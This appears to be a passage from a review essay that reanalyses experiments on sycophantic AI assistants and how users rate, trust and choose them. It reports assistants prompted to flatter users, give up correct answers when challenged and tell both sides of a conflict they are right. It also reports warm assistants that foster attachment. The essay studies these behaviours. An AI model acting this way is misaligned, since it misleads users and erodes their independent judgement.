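Perceived bias is better treated as a separate outcome from trust, because a reader can think a campaigning newspaper heavily biased and still rely on its reporting of a vote. The trust questionnaire in the *Science* experiments has items on an assistant's truthfulness and integrity but none on its impartiality.

Participants were also half right about bias. They were right that the disagreeable chatbot was biased, since it was instructed to question whatever view they held. But they saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased, although it was instructed to affirm their views. If they had been judging slant, they should have rated both chatbots as biased. A general suspicion that chatbots lean left would not easily explain the difference either. Research cited in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) does find a left-leaning bias in language models, but the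 disagreeable chatbot argued against gun control with its supporters and for it with its opponents, and the samples were roughly balanced between the parties.

So agreement itself seems to make a chatbot look unbiased. This need not involve vanity. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that her view of gun control is right, and thinks there is an even chance that the chatbot is biased. She expects an unbiased chatbot to reach the right answer, so in her eyes it has an 80% chance of agreeing with her. A biased one might lean either way, so it has a 50% chance. If the chatbot agrees, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives

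P(unbiased | agrees) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.62.

If it disagrees,

P(unbiased | disagrees) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29.

She now thinks the agreeing chatbot is probably unbiased and the disagreeing one is probably biased, even though neither flattered her. If she had started out 95% certain that her side was right, the probability of being unbiased would be about 0.66 for the agreeing chatbot and 0.09 for the disagreeing one. For someone with no idea which side is right, it would stay at 0.5 for both.

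On this account, the gap in perceived bias should be widest among people who were most certain beforehand. Rathje and colleagues recorded certainty before the chat, so their data could be used to test this. The test wouldn't be decisive, because very certain people may also find contradiction more annoying, and annoyance could lower their ratings too. The woman in the example can't conclude from the chatbot's agreement that it would have told her if she were wrong. She assumes that a biased chatbot leans left or right regardless of who is talking to it, but a sycophantic chatbot leans towards the user. Once she allows for that, agreement is much weaker evidence of impartiality.

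The attitude results give another reason not to equate perceived bias with distrust. People regarded the disagreeable chatbot as highly biased, yet on average it made attitudes less extreme and less certain. A sycophantic chatbot that offered only agreement did not detectably make people more extreme, which is odd if they saw it as an impartial judge whose opinion counted. Averages can't settle this, because the participants whose attitudes changed may have been the ones who saw little bias. Still, the ratings seem to reflect how people felt about the chatbot's position more than how far they would let it influence them.

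Rathje and colleagues compare chatbots with one another, so "highly biased" doesn't mean more biased than a person would seem. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites Lu and colleagues' finding that people view chatbots as less biased than human sources and as having less intent to persuade, which makes people less resistant to opposing views. A disagreeable chatbot could therefore seem far more biased than a sycophantic one but still fairer than an argumentative person.

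### Is a disagreeable chatbot a candid one?

The disagreeable chatbot belongs with the challenging assistants because its task was to question the user's beliefs and present alternatives. That is milder than telling someone her conduct was morally unacceptable, as the disapproving assistant in the *Science* live chats had to do. But most people would want something different from a candid adviser, who might agree with a supporter of gun control about one claim, correct her on another, and point out that a third depends on how much weight she gives to liberty. A chatbot instructed to question beliefs can't choose among these responses, because it has to oppose the user's position, whatever it is, just as the sycophantic chatbot has to support it.

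*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots that reinforced people's views, balanced them or opposed them. Participants tended to praise the opposing chatbot for its good reasoning and logical arguments, while they mainly described the other two as responsive, friendly and knowledgeable. However, some found the opposing chatbot rigid, and two of the roughly thirty people who used it (7%) said that it sometimes changed its opinion, which made it seem less reliable. That is very little evidence, but a chatbot that must oppose its user is likely to run into this problem, because when the user concedes a point, it must either agree with her or abandon what it has just argued.

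The praise for the opposing chatbot's reasoning suggests that people can dislike such a chatbot's manner, or think it one-sided, and still value what it says. A study that measures only enjoyment and perceived bias would miss this.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants talked with chatbots that represented either their own political side or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue. Most participants could tell afterwards which stance the chatbot had taken, but accuracy was lower when it had disagreed, particularly when it represented their own side. The researchers suggest that its respectful tone may have made the disagreement seem less oppositional. Participants may also have missed the disagreement because they didn't expect their own side to contradict them.

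A candid, respectful assistant might therefore avoid much of the penalty the disagreeable chatbot incurred. But some users might rate it as unbiased because they did not notice it disagreed with them, so an experiment on such an assistant would need to ask users what position they thought it took.

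## Comparison with an ordinary assistant: does extra flattery raise ratings?

Two experiments from 2026 compared a default assistant with a more agreeable one and a more candid one. In both, people liked the candid assistant least, and the agreeable one did about as well as the default. The default assistant is needed because comparing only a flattering assistant with a critical one can't show whether people would like an ordinary assistant better if it flattered them more.

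Carro also included a default assistant, as did Rathje and colleagues. But Naveed and Fain tested two levels of flattery above the default and used benchmarks to measure how much their assistants actually differed.

### Four versions of one model

All four assistants ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One was the default version, one was objective, and two were sycophantic. The soft-sycophantic version was told to open with agreement, raise any concern gently, and treat a user's objection as a strong reason to move towards the user's position. The hard-sycophantic version was told never to tell users they were wrong, and to back down when challenged even if it had the right answer.

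The NLP Survey benchmark consists of two-option questions in which a user first states a view. A model that ignored the user's view would match it about half the time. The objective version matched it 54.8% of the time, the default 71.7% and the hard-sycophantic version 89.5%. The percentages for other benchmarks follow.

| Benchmark result | Objective | Default | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
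|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers still correct after a simulated user kept disputing them | 81.9 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 8.7 |
| Replies that validated the user | 50.1 | 78.4 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing | 20.3 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 71.6 |
| Conflicts in which the model told both parties, separately, that they were in the right | 19.4 | 24.6 | 40.7 | 62.7 |

All four versions of the model scored between 53% and 54.3% on a general-knowledge test without pressure from a user, so the instructions did not make the model more or less knowledgeable. The versions differed in how readily they gave up a correct answer.

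How much the versions differ also depends on the behaviour. The default already validated users in more than three-quarters of its replies, and the two sycophantic versions validated them equally often. Another test checked whether feedback on a piece of work became more positive once the user claimed to like it. Excluding ties, the default's feedback did so in 94.7% of comparisons, slightly more often than that of either sycophantic version. So there was little room to add praise. The hard-sycophantic version differed mainly in that it gave in on facts and accepted whatever the user assumed.

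### Which participants rated the assistants

The ratings come from 200 people in the United States who discussed policy with one of the four versions. Another 198 people used the assistants to revise emails, but Naveed and Fain report how that group's writing changed, not what the group thought of the assistant.

Each person in the discussion study talked about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. After each conversation, they rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the assistant had treated their viewpoint respectfully, that they trusted its information and reasoning, and that they were satisfied overall. The trust question is closest to performance trust because it concerns the quality of the answers, not honesty or goodwill.

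The objective version scored lower than the default on all three measures, by 0.78 points for respect (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.03), 0.64 for satisfaction (0.39 to 0.90) and 0.52 for trust (0.25 to 0.78). These gaps are adjusted for the topic and for participants' initial opinion, confidence and familiarity with it.

Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on any of the three. The published estimates compare each version with the objective one, but subtraction gives the comparison with the default. For the soft-sycophantic version's satisfaction rating,

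soft − default = (objective − default) − (objective − soft) = −0.64 − (−0.47) = −0.17.

| Difference from the default, in points | Objective | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | −0.78 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| Satisfaction | −0.64 | −0.17 | −0.12 |

If these groups varied about as much as the others, the sycophantic figures have a margin of error of about ±0.3 points. None of them clearly differs from zero, and both satisfaction figures are negative.

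The only gap in trust that Naveed and Fain report is between the default assistant and the objective version, which people trusted less. The experiment therefore does not show that people trust a sycophantic assistant more than an objective one. The default had the highest average trust rating, 4.26 out of 5. Both sycophantic versions scored lower, though not by enough to rule out chance. That at least fits the rise and fall in trust that Yu and Rau found.

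The penalty for candour was large, at 0.52 points, or 13% of the 1-to-5 range. The gap in performance trust in the *Science* live chats was 0.43 points, or 7% of the 1-to-7 range. The comparison is rough because the topics and questions differ. But one might have expected people to mind the objective assistant less than an assistant that had to condemn their conduct, since the objective assistant could agree with those who had a good case.

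The objective assistant may have scored lower partly because it made people less confident in their opinions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% of discussions with the default. This difference of 10.3 percentage points could account for at most 0.41 points of the 0.64-point gap in satisfaction, even if satisfaction in each of those extra discussions had dropped from the top score to the bottom one (4 × 0.103 ≈ 0.41). People must therefore also have been less satisfied with many discussions that didn't lower their confidence.

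People did not talk longer with the assistants they liked better. They averaged 3.57 exchanges per discussion with the objective version, 3.38 with the default, 3.41 with the soft-sycophantic version and 3.28 with the hard-sycophantic one, differences that could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence about how much people wanted to talk, however, because most participants probably did only what the task required. They were asked to complete at least four exchanges and advised to stop by six or seven, though a fault in the interface let some finish sooner, and everyone received the same fee. The questionnaire also had no question about whether they would use the assistant again.

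### Feedback on emails

The people who revised emails had a more practical reason to want candour. They first wrote two emails without help, a complaint about a wrong pair of headphones and a message to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They then got at least two rounds of feedback on each email and revised it themselves.

Participants with the objective version added an average of 14.7 words to a draft, compared with 8.9 for the default and 6.7 for the soft-sycophantic version. Only the difference between objective and soft-sycophantic was statistically reliable. The extra revision did not produce detectably better emails. Drafts improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a 0-to-5 scale, as graded by another OpenAI model, and final quality was about the same in all four groups. Nearly two-thirds of participants described their written English as advanced, so many may not have needed much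 help with a short complaint.

There are no ratings from this group. Someone who asks for criticism of a draft might well not mind getting it, and might even be annoyed by an assistant that calls every draft excellent. The objective assistant's lower ratings come from conversations in which people gave their opinions on public questions and the assistant criticized their reasoning, whether or not they had asked it to.

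### Advice about a relationship

The other experiment was about private life rather than policy. Hall and Hart (2026) published it in *Computers in Human Behavior* as *Does AI encourage lax thinking?* Lee (2026) describes the design and the direction of the results, but not the size of the differences, in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a post on a Korean blog that discloses its use of AI in writing.

Each of the 438 participants chose a romantic or relationship issue that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model in its default form. Lee imagines a user who has been brooding for days and asks whether they are right not to get in touch first. The validating chatbot would tell them their feelings are justified, while the challenging one would point out that the other person may be thinking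 the same and ask what the user could lose by waiting.

People who talked to the validating chatbot were more drawn to it, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and explained their thoughts in more depth, which Hall and Hart interpret as greater cognitive engagement, meaning effort spent thinking the problem through.

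People were about as drawn to the default chatbot as to the validating one, enjoyed it about as much and put in about as much thought. This suggests that instructing the model to validate users changed little because it was already doing so. Both chatbots also had the drawback that their users put in less thought than those who were challenged.

Participants reported learning more from the challenging chatbot, but nobody tested them, and as Lee notes, the experiment did not measure whether they made better decisions. Longer messages are ambiguous too. A person may write more because a question has made her think, or because she is defending herself against a chatbot that seems to have misunderstood her. Even so, participants preferred to return to the validating chatbot, so for a relationship problem, at least, feeling that they had learned more did not make up for a less pleasant conversation.

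### A ceiling on approval

The two experiments suggest that approval has an upper limit and that ordinary assistants have already reached it. Making an assistant more candid than the default lowers approval, but making it more flattering does not raise it.

The pattern is clearest when satisfaction is compared with agreement. On the NLP Survey benchmark, the default version's agreement rate is 17 percentage points from the objective version's and 18 from the hard-sycophantic version's. Yet users rated their satisfaction 0.64 points higher with the default than with the objective version, and only 0.12 points lower with the hard-sycophantic version than with the default, which is indistinguishable from no change.

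Part of this may be a limit of the questionnaire. The default's average satisfaction rating was 4.41 out of 5. Let p be the share of ratings that were 5. All the others were 4 or less, so

4.41 ≤ 5p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + p,

and p is at least 0.41. At least two in five discussions with the default therefore got the highest possible score, and a more flattering assistant could not have improved on those. If participants had been able to answer on a longer scale, or had compared two assistants directly, a small preference for extra flattery might have shown up. But the scale can't be the whole story. More than half of the ratings might still have been below the top, and the averages for the sycophantic versions did not even move in the right direction.

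To establish that extra flattery has no effect, researchers would normally use an equivalence test. They decide in advance how small a difference would be negligible, say 0.1 points, and check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that range. Naveed and Fain report no such test, and with about 50 people per version, they would have been very unlikely to pass a strict one. Their estimates are compatible with the hard-sycophantic version raising satisfaction by almost 0.2 points and respect by about 0.3.

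Hall and Hart had more people. If they divided them evenly, each chatbot had about 146 users, and the 95% margin of error for Cohen's d was roughly

1.96 × √(2/146) ≈ 0.23.

So even if the validating and default chatbots had scored the same, the validating one's true advantage could have been 0.2, which might matter to a company with millions of users. But the two experiments make it unlikely that extra flattery would raise approval by nearly as much as candour lowers it.

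Approval might level off for several reasons. The simplest is that people enjoy being validated and the default already validates them most of the time, so an assistant that does it in 94% of replies instead of 78% may feel much the same. Developers also train their models partly on what people rate highly, so the default is probably already close to what people like. Familiarity could play a part too, since half of the participants in the policy discussions used chatbots every day and the default may have behaved as they thought a chatbot should.

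Another possibility is that participants never saw much of the extra sycophancy. The largest difference between the default and hard-sycophantic versions was in factual accuracy under pressure, which fell from 59.6% to 8.7%. Someone who thinks a four-day week would be good for people is unlikely to notice this drop, because the question has no settled answer for the assistant to abandon. She might have rated the assistant much lower if it had agreed with a claim she insisted on and later found to be false. We therefore can't assume that satisfaction would also plateau on questions whose answers people can check.

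For the same reason, the phrase "accuracy-approval gap" in the paper's title needs careful reading. The objective version was more accurate on benchmark questions, but people liked it less in separate conversations about policy. No participant chose between a true answer and a pleasant one. Naveed and Fain acknowledge this and say accuracy, agreement and style should be examined within the same interaction.

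An unchanged average could also hide opposite reactions. If extra flattery pleased a third of users enough to raise their ratings by half a point, irritated another third enough to lower theirs by the same amount, and made no difference to the rest, the average would stay the same. A company that offered people a choice of personality would want to know about these differences, but a comparison between groups can't reveal them because each participant used only one version.

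### Disagreement or manner?

The ceiling on ratings applies to extra flattery. The lower ratings for candour are hard to interpret for a different reason. Naveed and Fain changed the assistant's manner as well as its readiness to agree, and they say they cannot separate the effects of the two.

The versions' instructions differed in several ways at once. The objective version was told to be "direct and respectful, not combative", to "skip unnecessary praise and filler", to stop once it had made its point, and to point out gaps in the user's logic without being asked. Both sycophantic versions were told to be warm and supportive. Participants may have disliked being contradicted, but they may just as easily have disliked a short, dry reply that went straight to the flaw in what they had written.

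Suppose a participant favours a four-day week because people would be less tired. A blunt assistant might reply, "That doesn't settle it. A hospital would need more staff to cover the fifth day." A friendlier one could make the same objection by saying, "Less tiredness would be a real benefit, and it's a good reason to take the idea seriously. What would you do about hospitals, which would need more staff to cover the fifth day?" If people rated the friendlier reply as highly as the default assistant's usual agreement, the blunt assistant's lower ratings would be due to its manner, and developers could avoid them without making the assistant less candid.

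Some of the ratings suggest that manner mattered. The objective version lost most on respect and least on trust in its information and reasoning, as one would expect if people found it more curt than wrong. But some people find disagreement disrespectful however the assistant words it. In the *Science* experiments, warmth closed the gap in moral trust for written replies, but politeness did not close it in the live chats. Manner probably explains much of the penalty, but not all of it.

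It is also unclear how much more candid an assistant could become before approval began to fall. On the NLP Survey benchmark, no version lay between the objective one, at 54.8% agreement, and the default, at 71.7%. Satisfaction might fall steadily with every reduction in sycophancy between those points. Or it might stay level down to 60% agreement and then drop, in which case a company could make the default noticeably more candid without hurting its ratings.

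## Repeated use and a free choice among three assistants

The ratings described so far come from short encounters, and most compare a sycophantic assistant with one that criticised users or already flattered them somewhat. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to address both limits in five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in the United States. They built an assistant that neither affirmed nor criticised users, followed people who used their assistants for three weeks, and let another group try three assistants and pick one.

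### How the neutral assistant was made

All the assistants ran on the same version of GPT-4o. A single set of instructions made the sycophantic one agree with users and support their views. The neutral one needed two steps, because GPT-4o tends to agree with users even without being told to. It first wrote a reply under instructions that did not mention taking a stance, and a second call to a language model then removed any validating or affirming language. The challenging assistant used the neutral one's instructions plus a hidden exchange in which a user tells the model to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning.

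Suppose a woman writes that she wants to leave her job without another lined up. The first draft might read: "It makes sense that you want out, and it takes courage to admit it. Some people resign first so they can search full time. Others wait for an offer because they need the salary." The second step would cut the opening sentence and keep the rest. The sycophantic assistant might tell her, "You're right to go. You've given them more than enough."

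If a user rates the sycophantic assistant higher than the neutral one, resentment at being criticised can't be the reason, though it could have been in the *Science* experiments.

However, the editing step removes both deserved and undeserved affirmation. If the woman's manager had cheated her out of her pay, the neutral assistant would still not tell her that she had good reason to be angry. So the comparison isolates affirmation in general rather than unwarranted affirmation, and its baseline is probably cooler than the chatbots people are used to. A candid friend would give more affirmation than the neutral assistant and less than the affirming one.

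### Kinds of support after one conversation

In Study 1, 228 people rated how important four kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI system. In Study 2, 391 other people described a personal situation they wanted advice on, discussed it with the sycophantic or the neutral assistant, and rated how much of each kind of support the assistant gave them. The table gives both results as Cohen's d.

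| Kind of support | Lead of the sycophantic assistant over the neutral one (Study 2) | Extra importance when it comes from a close person rather than an AI (Study 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Certainty (confidence about next steps) | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Informational (practical advice, new perspectives) | 0.07 | −0.04 |

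The sycophantic assistant's lead in esteem support is large by the standards of this research. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random user of the sycophantic assistant would give a higher rating than a random user of the neutral one about 70% of the time. For informational support the figure is 52%, close to chance. With roughly 195 people per assistant, each d in the Study 2 column has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the sycophantic assistant could have either a small lead or a small deficit in informational support.

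People credited the sycophantic assistant with more care and more encouragement, but not with detectably better advice, so they were not simply rating it highly on everything because they enjoyed the chat. In the *Science* live chats, by contrast, the sycophantic assistant also led on response quality and performance trust. The comparison is loose because the questions were different, but it supports the suspicion that some of that lead came from the disapproving assistant's harshness. The result is harder to interpret because the informational item includes "new perspectives", which the neutral assistant was instructed to provide. This gave the neutral assistant an advantage on that item, but the sycophantic assistant still scored about the same.

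Study 1 also shows that what people say they want is a poor guide to what will impress them. The sycophantic assistant had its biggest leads in the kinds of support that people considered more important from a friend or relative than from a machine. People gave the chatbot credit for reassurance even though they may not have asked for it.

### Twelve conversations over three weeks

Study 4 tested whether this wears off, using 1,364 participants recruited to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Those with an assistant (sycophantic, neutral or challenging) had twelve conversations over three weeks, each on a topic they picked from a list of sixteen, such as relationships, career decisions or everyday habits. Each conversation had to last between seven and twenty turns. A fourth group used no assistant and filled in only the first and last surveys.

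Users of the sycophantic assistant felt more understood than users of either alternative, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. They were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral assistant.

Users' ratings of how understood they felt rose slightly over the three weeks for both the sycophantic and the neutral assistant, while their other ratings stayed flat or fell slightly. The rise was faster for the sycophantic assistant, which had also started higher. The assistants had no memory of earlier conversations, so the rise can't have come from an assistant getting to know its user. Users may have learned what to discuss and how to phrase it. Or those who felt misunderstood may have dropped out, which would raise the average among the rest. But about the same share of users left each arm, so dropout would explain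 the faster rise for the sycophantic assistant only if different kinds of people were leaving each one.

The lead in helpfulness seems at odds with the near-tie on informational support in Study 2. The most likely explanation is that "helpful" has a broader meaning, since a conversation can help someone feel calmer and more confident even if they learn nothing from it.

Each week, participants also rated separately how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their assistant and to close friends and family. They still favoured friends and family, but by 0.37 points less (on a seven-point scale) with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

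This effect is modest, and probably smaller than its reported d of 0.33 suggests. With about 340 people in each arm, the standard error of d is about 0.08, so a d of 0.33 would be about four standard errors from zero, with a p-value far below 0.001. The reported p-value, after correction for multiple comparisons, is 0.034, which corresponds to between 2.1 and 2.4 standard errors, or a d of just under 0.2. The two figures probably disagree because the published d divides by a narrower spread, such as the week-to-week variation in each person's answers, instead of the spread between people used for the other experiments here. Using the spread between people, a random user of the sycophantic assistant would have the smaller gap about 55% of the time.

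The gap can also narrow without the person wanting to return to the assistant more. If a person's inclination is 4 for the assistant and 5 for friends, the gap shrinks by 0.37 whether the assistant's score rises to 4.37 or the friends' score falls to 4.63.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups works through an intermediate variable. Feeling understood accounted for 59% of the effect, the helpfulness of the conversations for 48% and positive mood for 34%. Greater certainty did not mediate the effect. The three percentages add up to more than 100% because the variables overlap: people who feel understood also tend to feel better and to call the conversation helpful. The researchers assigned the assistants at random but could not assign anyone to feel understood, so these correlations fit the explanation but don't prove it.

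Users of the sycophantic assistant also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one, with average ratings of 5.51 and 5.70 out of 7.

### What paid attendance says about return

Among people assigned to an assistant, 84.3% completed all twelve conversations. Dropout did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging arms. These results provide very little evidence about whether people return to a challenging assistant as readily as to a flattering one.

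Participants came back because they were paid to. They earned about $12 an hour across the five studies, and those in the three-week study got another $10 for finishing all twelve sessions. Someone who found the challenging assistant tiresome would have affected the dropout rates only if they disliked it enough to give up money. The rates do rule out a strong aversion, since they would have shown large numbers of people leaving the challenging arm. But with groups of this size, a difference of up to about five percentage points could have gone undetected.

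Paid attendance doesn't measure how much participants liked or disliked an assistant. Someone who would happily have talked to the sycophantic assistant every night would still be recorded as attending twelve times. A better test would leave the assistants available after the last session, without paying participants to use them, and record who opened them again. Stated intentions, such as those Cheng and colleagues recorded after a single conversation, don't measure whether people return by choice either.

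Study 4 does establish that the sycophantic assistant's appeal lasted for at least three weeks among people who had to keep using it. This was not certain in advance, because users might well have tired of indiscriminate praise by the twelfth conversation.

### Liking less and wanting more

People usually want to continue what they enjoy, but they can also want to continue after they stop enjoying it, as some smokers do. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for this pattern over four weeks. They varied how far an assistant sought a relationship with its user. They did not set out to vary sycophancy, so their results can't be read as findings about it.

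A relationship-seeking assistant jokes, expresses emotion, claims experiences of its own, confides in the user and signals that it cares about their bond. The researchers produced this behaviour in Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, by adding a list of numbers called a steering vector to the model's internal activity. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The assistant was cold and formal at −1, unchanged at 0, and warmest and most sociable at 1.

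About 2,000 British adults talked with one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two types, at the start or later.

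Meanwhile, signs of attachment grew. Each week, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations with the AI were finished for the week. Agreement rose in every group, and faster in the relationship-seeking ones, but most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Those who had used relationship-seeking versions also ended the month 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship.

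Kirk and colleagues classified people by their individual trends and found that 23% wanted the assistant more while liking it less. They estimated that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

The one behavioural measure is less clear. At the end of the month, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to their assistant, and 44% did. They said goodbye to the warm and cold versions at similar rates overall, partly because a surprising number said goodbye to the coldest version. Attendance doesn't clarify the result either, since participants earned a fixed wage with bonuses for completing weeks, and dropout did not differ between versions.

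The trial offers indirect evidence about sycophancy, because relationship-seeking and sycophancy tend to occur together. In tests of the steered model, sycophancy scores rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a somewhat wider range of settings than the trial used. The relationship-seeking assistants were therefore probably more sycophantic too. But they did not simply agree with users, since half the participants discussed British policy with an assistant that argued for the proposal in question, whatever the participant's own view.

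Kirk and colleagues also found the opposite of one result in Study 4. Over the month, their users felt less connected to the assistant and less understood by it, and these feelings declined fastest with relationship-seeking versions. Ibrahim and colleagues found that feeling understood rose, and rose fastest with the sycophantic assistant. The models, topics and questions all differed, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. But people may also tire of a chatbot's jokes and confidences sooner than they tire of being told they are right. Until someone varies the two separately over several weeks, we shouldn't assume that the fading appeal Kirk and colleagues observed applies to sycophancy. Their more general lesson, that ratings can fall while the wish to continue grows, probably does apply, so ratings alone may not predict whether users return.

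### Choosing after trying all three

In Study 5, 500 people described a personal situation and had a three-turn conversation about it with each of three assistants. The assistants appeared as Models A, B and C in random order, with nothing to indicate which was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. Participants then chose the one they would most want to keep talking to, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a detectable difference.

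The published test compares the choices with an even three-way split, so "above chance" means above a third. The 95% confidence interval for the sycophantic share runs from about 50% to 59%, which makes it only just a majority. The test statistic also reveals how the other 227 people divided. It is

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 103.35,

where the expected number for each assistant is 500/3, or about 166.7. The sycophantic assistant's 273 choices contribute 67.8 of the total. The remaining 35.5 fits only one division of the other 227 choices, 125 and 102. The statistic can't tell us which of these numbers belongs to the neutral assistant and which to the challenging one, but either way the sycophantic assistant beat each of them by more than two to one.

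If users had chosen between only the sycophantic and neutral assistants, the sycophantic one would probably have done at least as well. Everyone who put it first would still prefer it, and some of those who chose the challenging assistant might pick it instead, so its share would be between 55% and 80%.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to. The three groups were statistically similar in how often they said their assistant gave the most useful advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people did not choose the sycophantic assistant for the quality of its advice, but some of them did give that reason, so it would be more exact to say that advice quality didn't distinguish them from the other groups. People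 who explain a choice they have just made also may not know why they made it.

Participants who chose the challenging assistant were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic one to say that their choice gave the most objective advice. In the political experiments, by contrast, people on average saw the disagreeable chatbot as highly biased. These findings are compatible, because the people who picked the challenging assistant were a self-selected minority who presumably liked being questioned. If a company gave everyone the most popular of the three, the sycophantic assistant, almost half of the participants would get one they had passed over.

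Three turns give users little more than a first impression of an assistant. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm assistants' lead in engagement was largest in the first session, so a choice made then would have overstated how engaging people found them a month later. Study 4 suggests that the appeal of sycophancy fades less than that of warmth, but its participants could not switch assistants.

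The preference may also depend on the task and on the alternative. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a large experiment on decisions such as how to invest money or how much of it to share with a stranger. People found a chatbot with extra sycophancy less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version, and were, if anything, less willing to use it again for a later task. The ordinary version already agreed with users and flattered them, whereas the neutral assistant in Study 5 had its affirmation edited out.

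## Questions with a right answer: when agreement lowers trust

People who argue that flattery lowers trust in an AI assistant will probably cite a 2024 experiment by Carro, in which people answered factual questions with help from either ordinary ChatGPT or a version built to agree with them. Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeable version.

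People seem to have relied less on the assistant Carro built. It is less clear whether they would also rely less on a subtler one, or whether they have to catch an assistant in an error before they stop trusting it.

### Three questions and an assistant that always agreed

The participants lived in the UK, the US, Australia or Canada and earned £1.50 each through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. They answered three questions with a limited set of possible answers, such as the month in which Napoleon died. For each question, they wrote down a first answer before they could consult the assistant, and then gave a final answer. They had to consult it on the first question but could skip it on the other two, and they could not look anything up elsewhere. After each question, half of each group saw the correct answer.

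Carro made the agreeable assistant with OpenAI's tool for customising ChatGPT, and instructed it to affirm whatever the user said, offer praise, sound enthusiastic and never correct a mistake. For example, if a participant guessed that Napoleon died in March, ordinary ChatGPT would normally tell her he died in May, while the agreeable version would congratulate her on her answer.

The 36-point gap between 94% and 58% has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But participants counted as not trusting the assistant if they skipped it, or gave a different answer from it, even once. The 21 people counted this way in the agreeable group may include some who gave up on the assistant after one question and others who skipped it only when they felt sure of the answer.

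The agreeable version repeats people's own answers, so a participant who won't change her answer counts as trusting it, though the same behaviour would count as distrust of ordinary ChatGPT. The measure therefore favours the agreeable version, which still scored far below ordinary ChatGPT. Much of the gap probably comes from people who chose not to consult the agreeable version.

They may simply have found it useless. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 25% chance that the answer is May. Ordinary ChatGPT, let's say, would confirm May 95% of the time if it was right and 1% of the time if it was wrong. If ChatGPT does confirm it, the probability that she is right becomes

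(0.25 × 0.95) / (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.01) ≈ 0.97.

The agreeable assistant confirms her guess whether it is right or wrong, so 0.95 and 0.01 both become 1, and the probability that her guess is right stays at 0.25. Once she realises this, she has no reason to ask it anything else, especially for a flat fee. She might still find it pleasant and harmless, but on a factual question, thinking an assistant useless in this way is close to having no performance trust in it.

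### Does distrust depend on seeing the correct answers?

Carro showed the answers to only half of each group to test whether people object to the agreement itself or only to the errors it leads to. Carro concludes that distrust arose in both cases, but the evidence is mixed. The first piece of evidence is an eight-item trust questionnaire that participants completed before and after the task.

| Assistant | Correct answers | Change in self-reported trust | p-value |
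|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Shown | Fell | 0.0016 |
| Agreeable | Not shown | No significant change | 0.26 |
| Ordinary ChatGPT | Shown | Rose | 0.011 |
| Ordinary ChatGPT | Not shown | Rose | 0.030 |

For the agreeable group as a whole, the average moved by less than one point on every item of the five-point scale.

On the face of it, people lost trust in the agreeable assistant only when they found out that it was wrong. But, as with the political chatbots, the proper test is whether the two changes differ from each other. If each subgroup had 25 people, the first two p-values correspond to t statistics (the average change divided by its standard error) of about 3.55 and 1.15. If trust fell in both subgroups, and the changes varied about equally, the difference between them is

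(3.55 − 1.15) / √2 ≈ 1.7

standard errors, a little short of the 2 or so that researchers usually require.

A better test of Carro's claim would compare the two subgroups that did not see the answers. Trust in ordinary ChatGPT rose in its subgroup (t ≈ 2.30). For the agreeable assistant, the change had a t of about 1.15 in absolute value, but Carro reports its direction only for the agreeable group as a whole. If trust fell in this subgroup, the two subgroups are (2.30 + 1.15) / √2 ≈ 2.4 standard errors apart, which would support the claim. If it rose slightly, they are only 0.8 standard errors apart, too little to support it.

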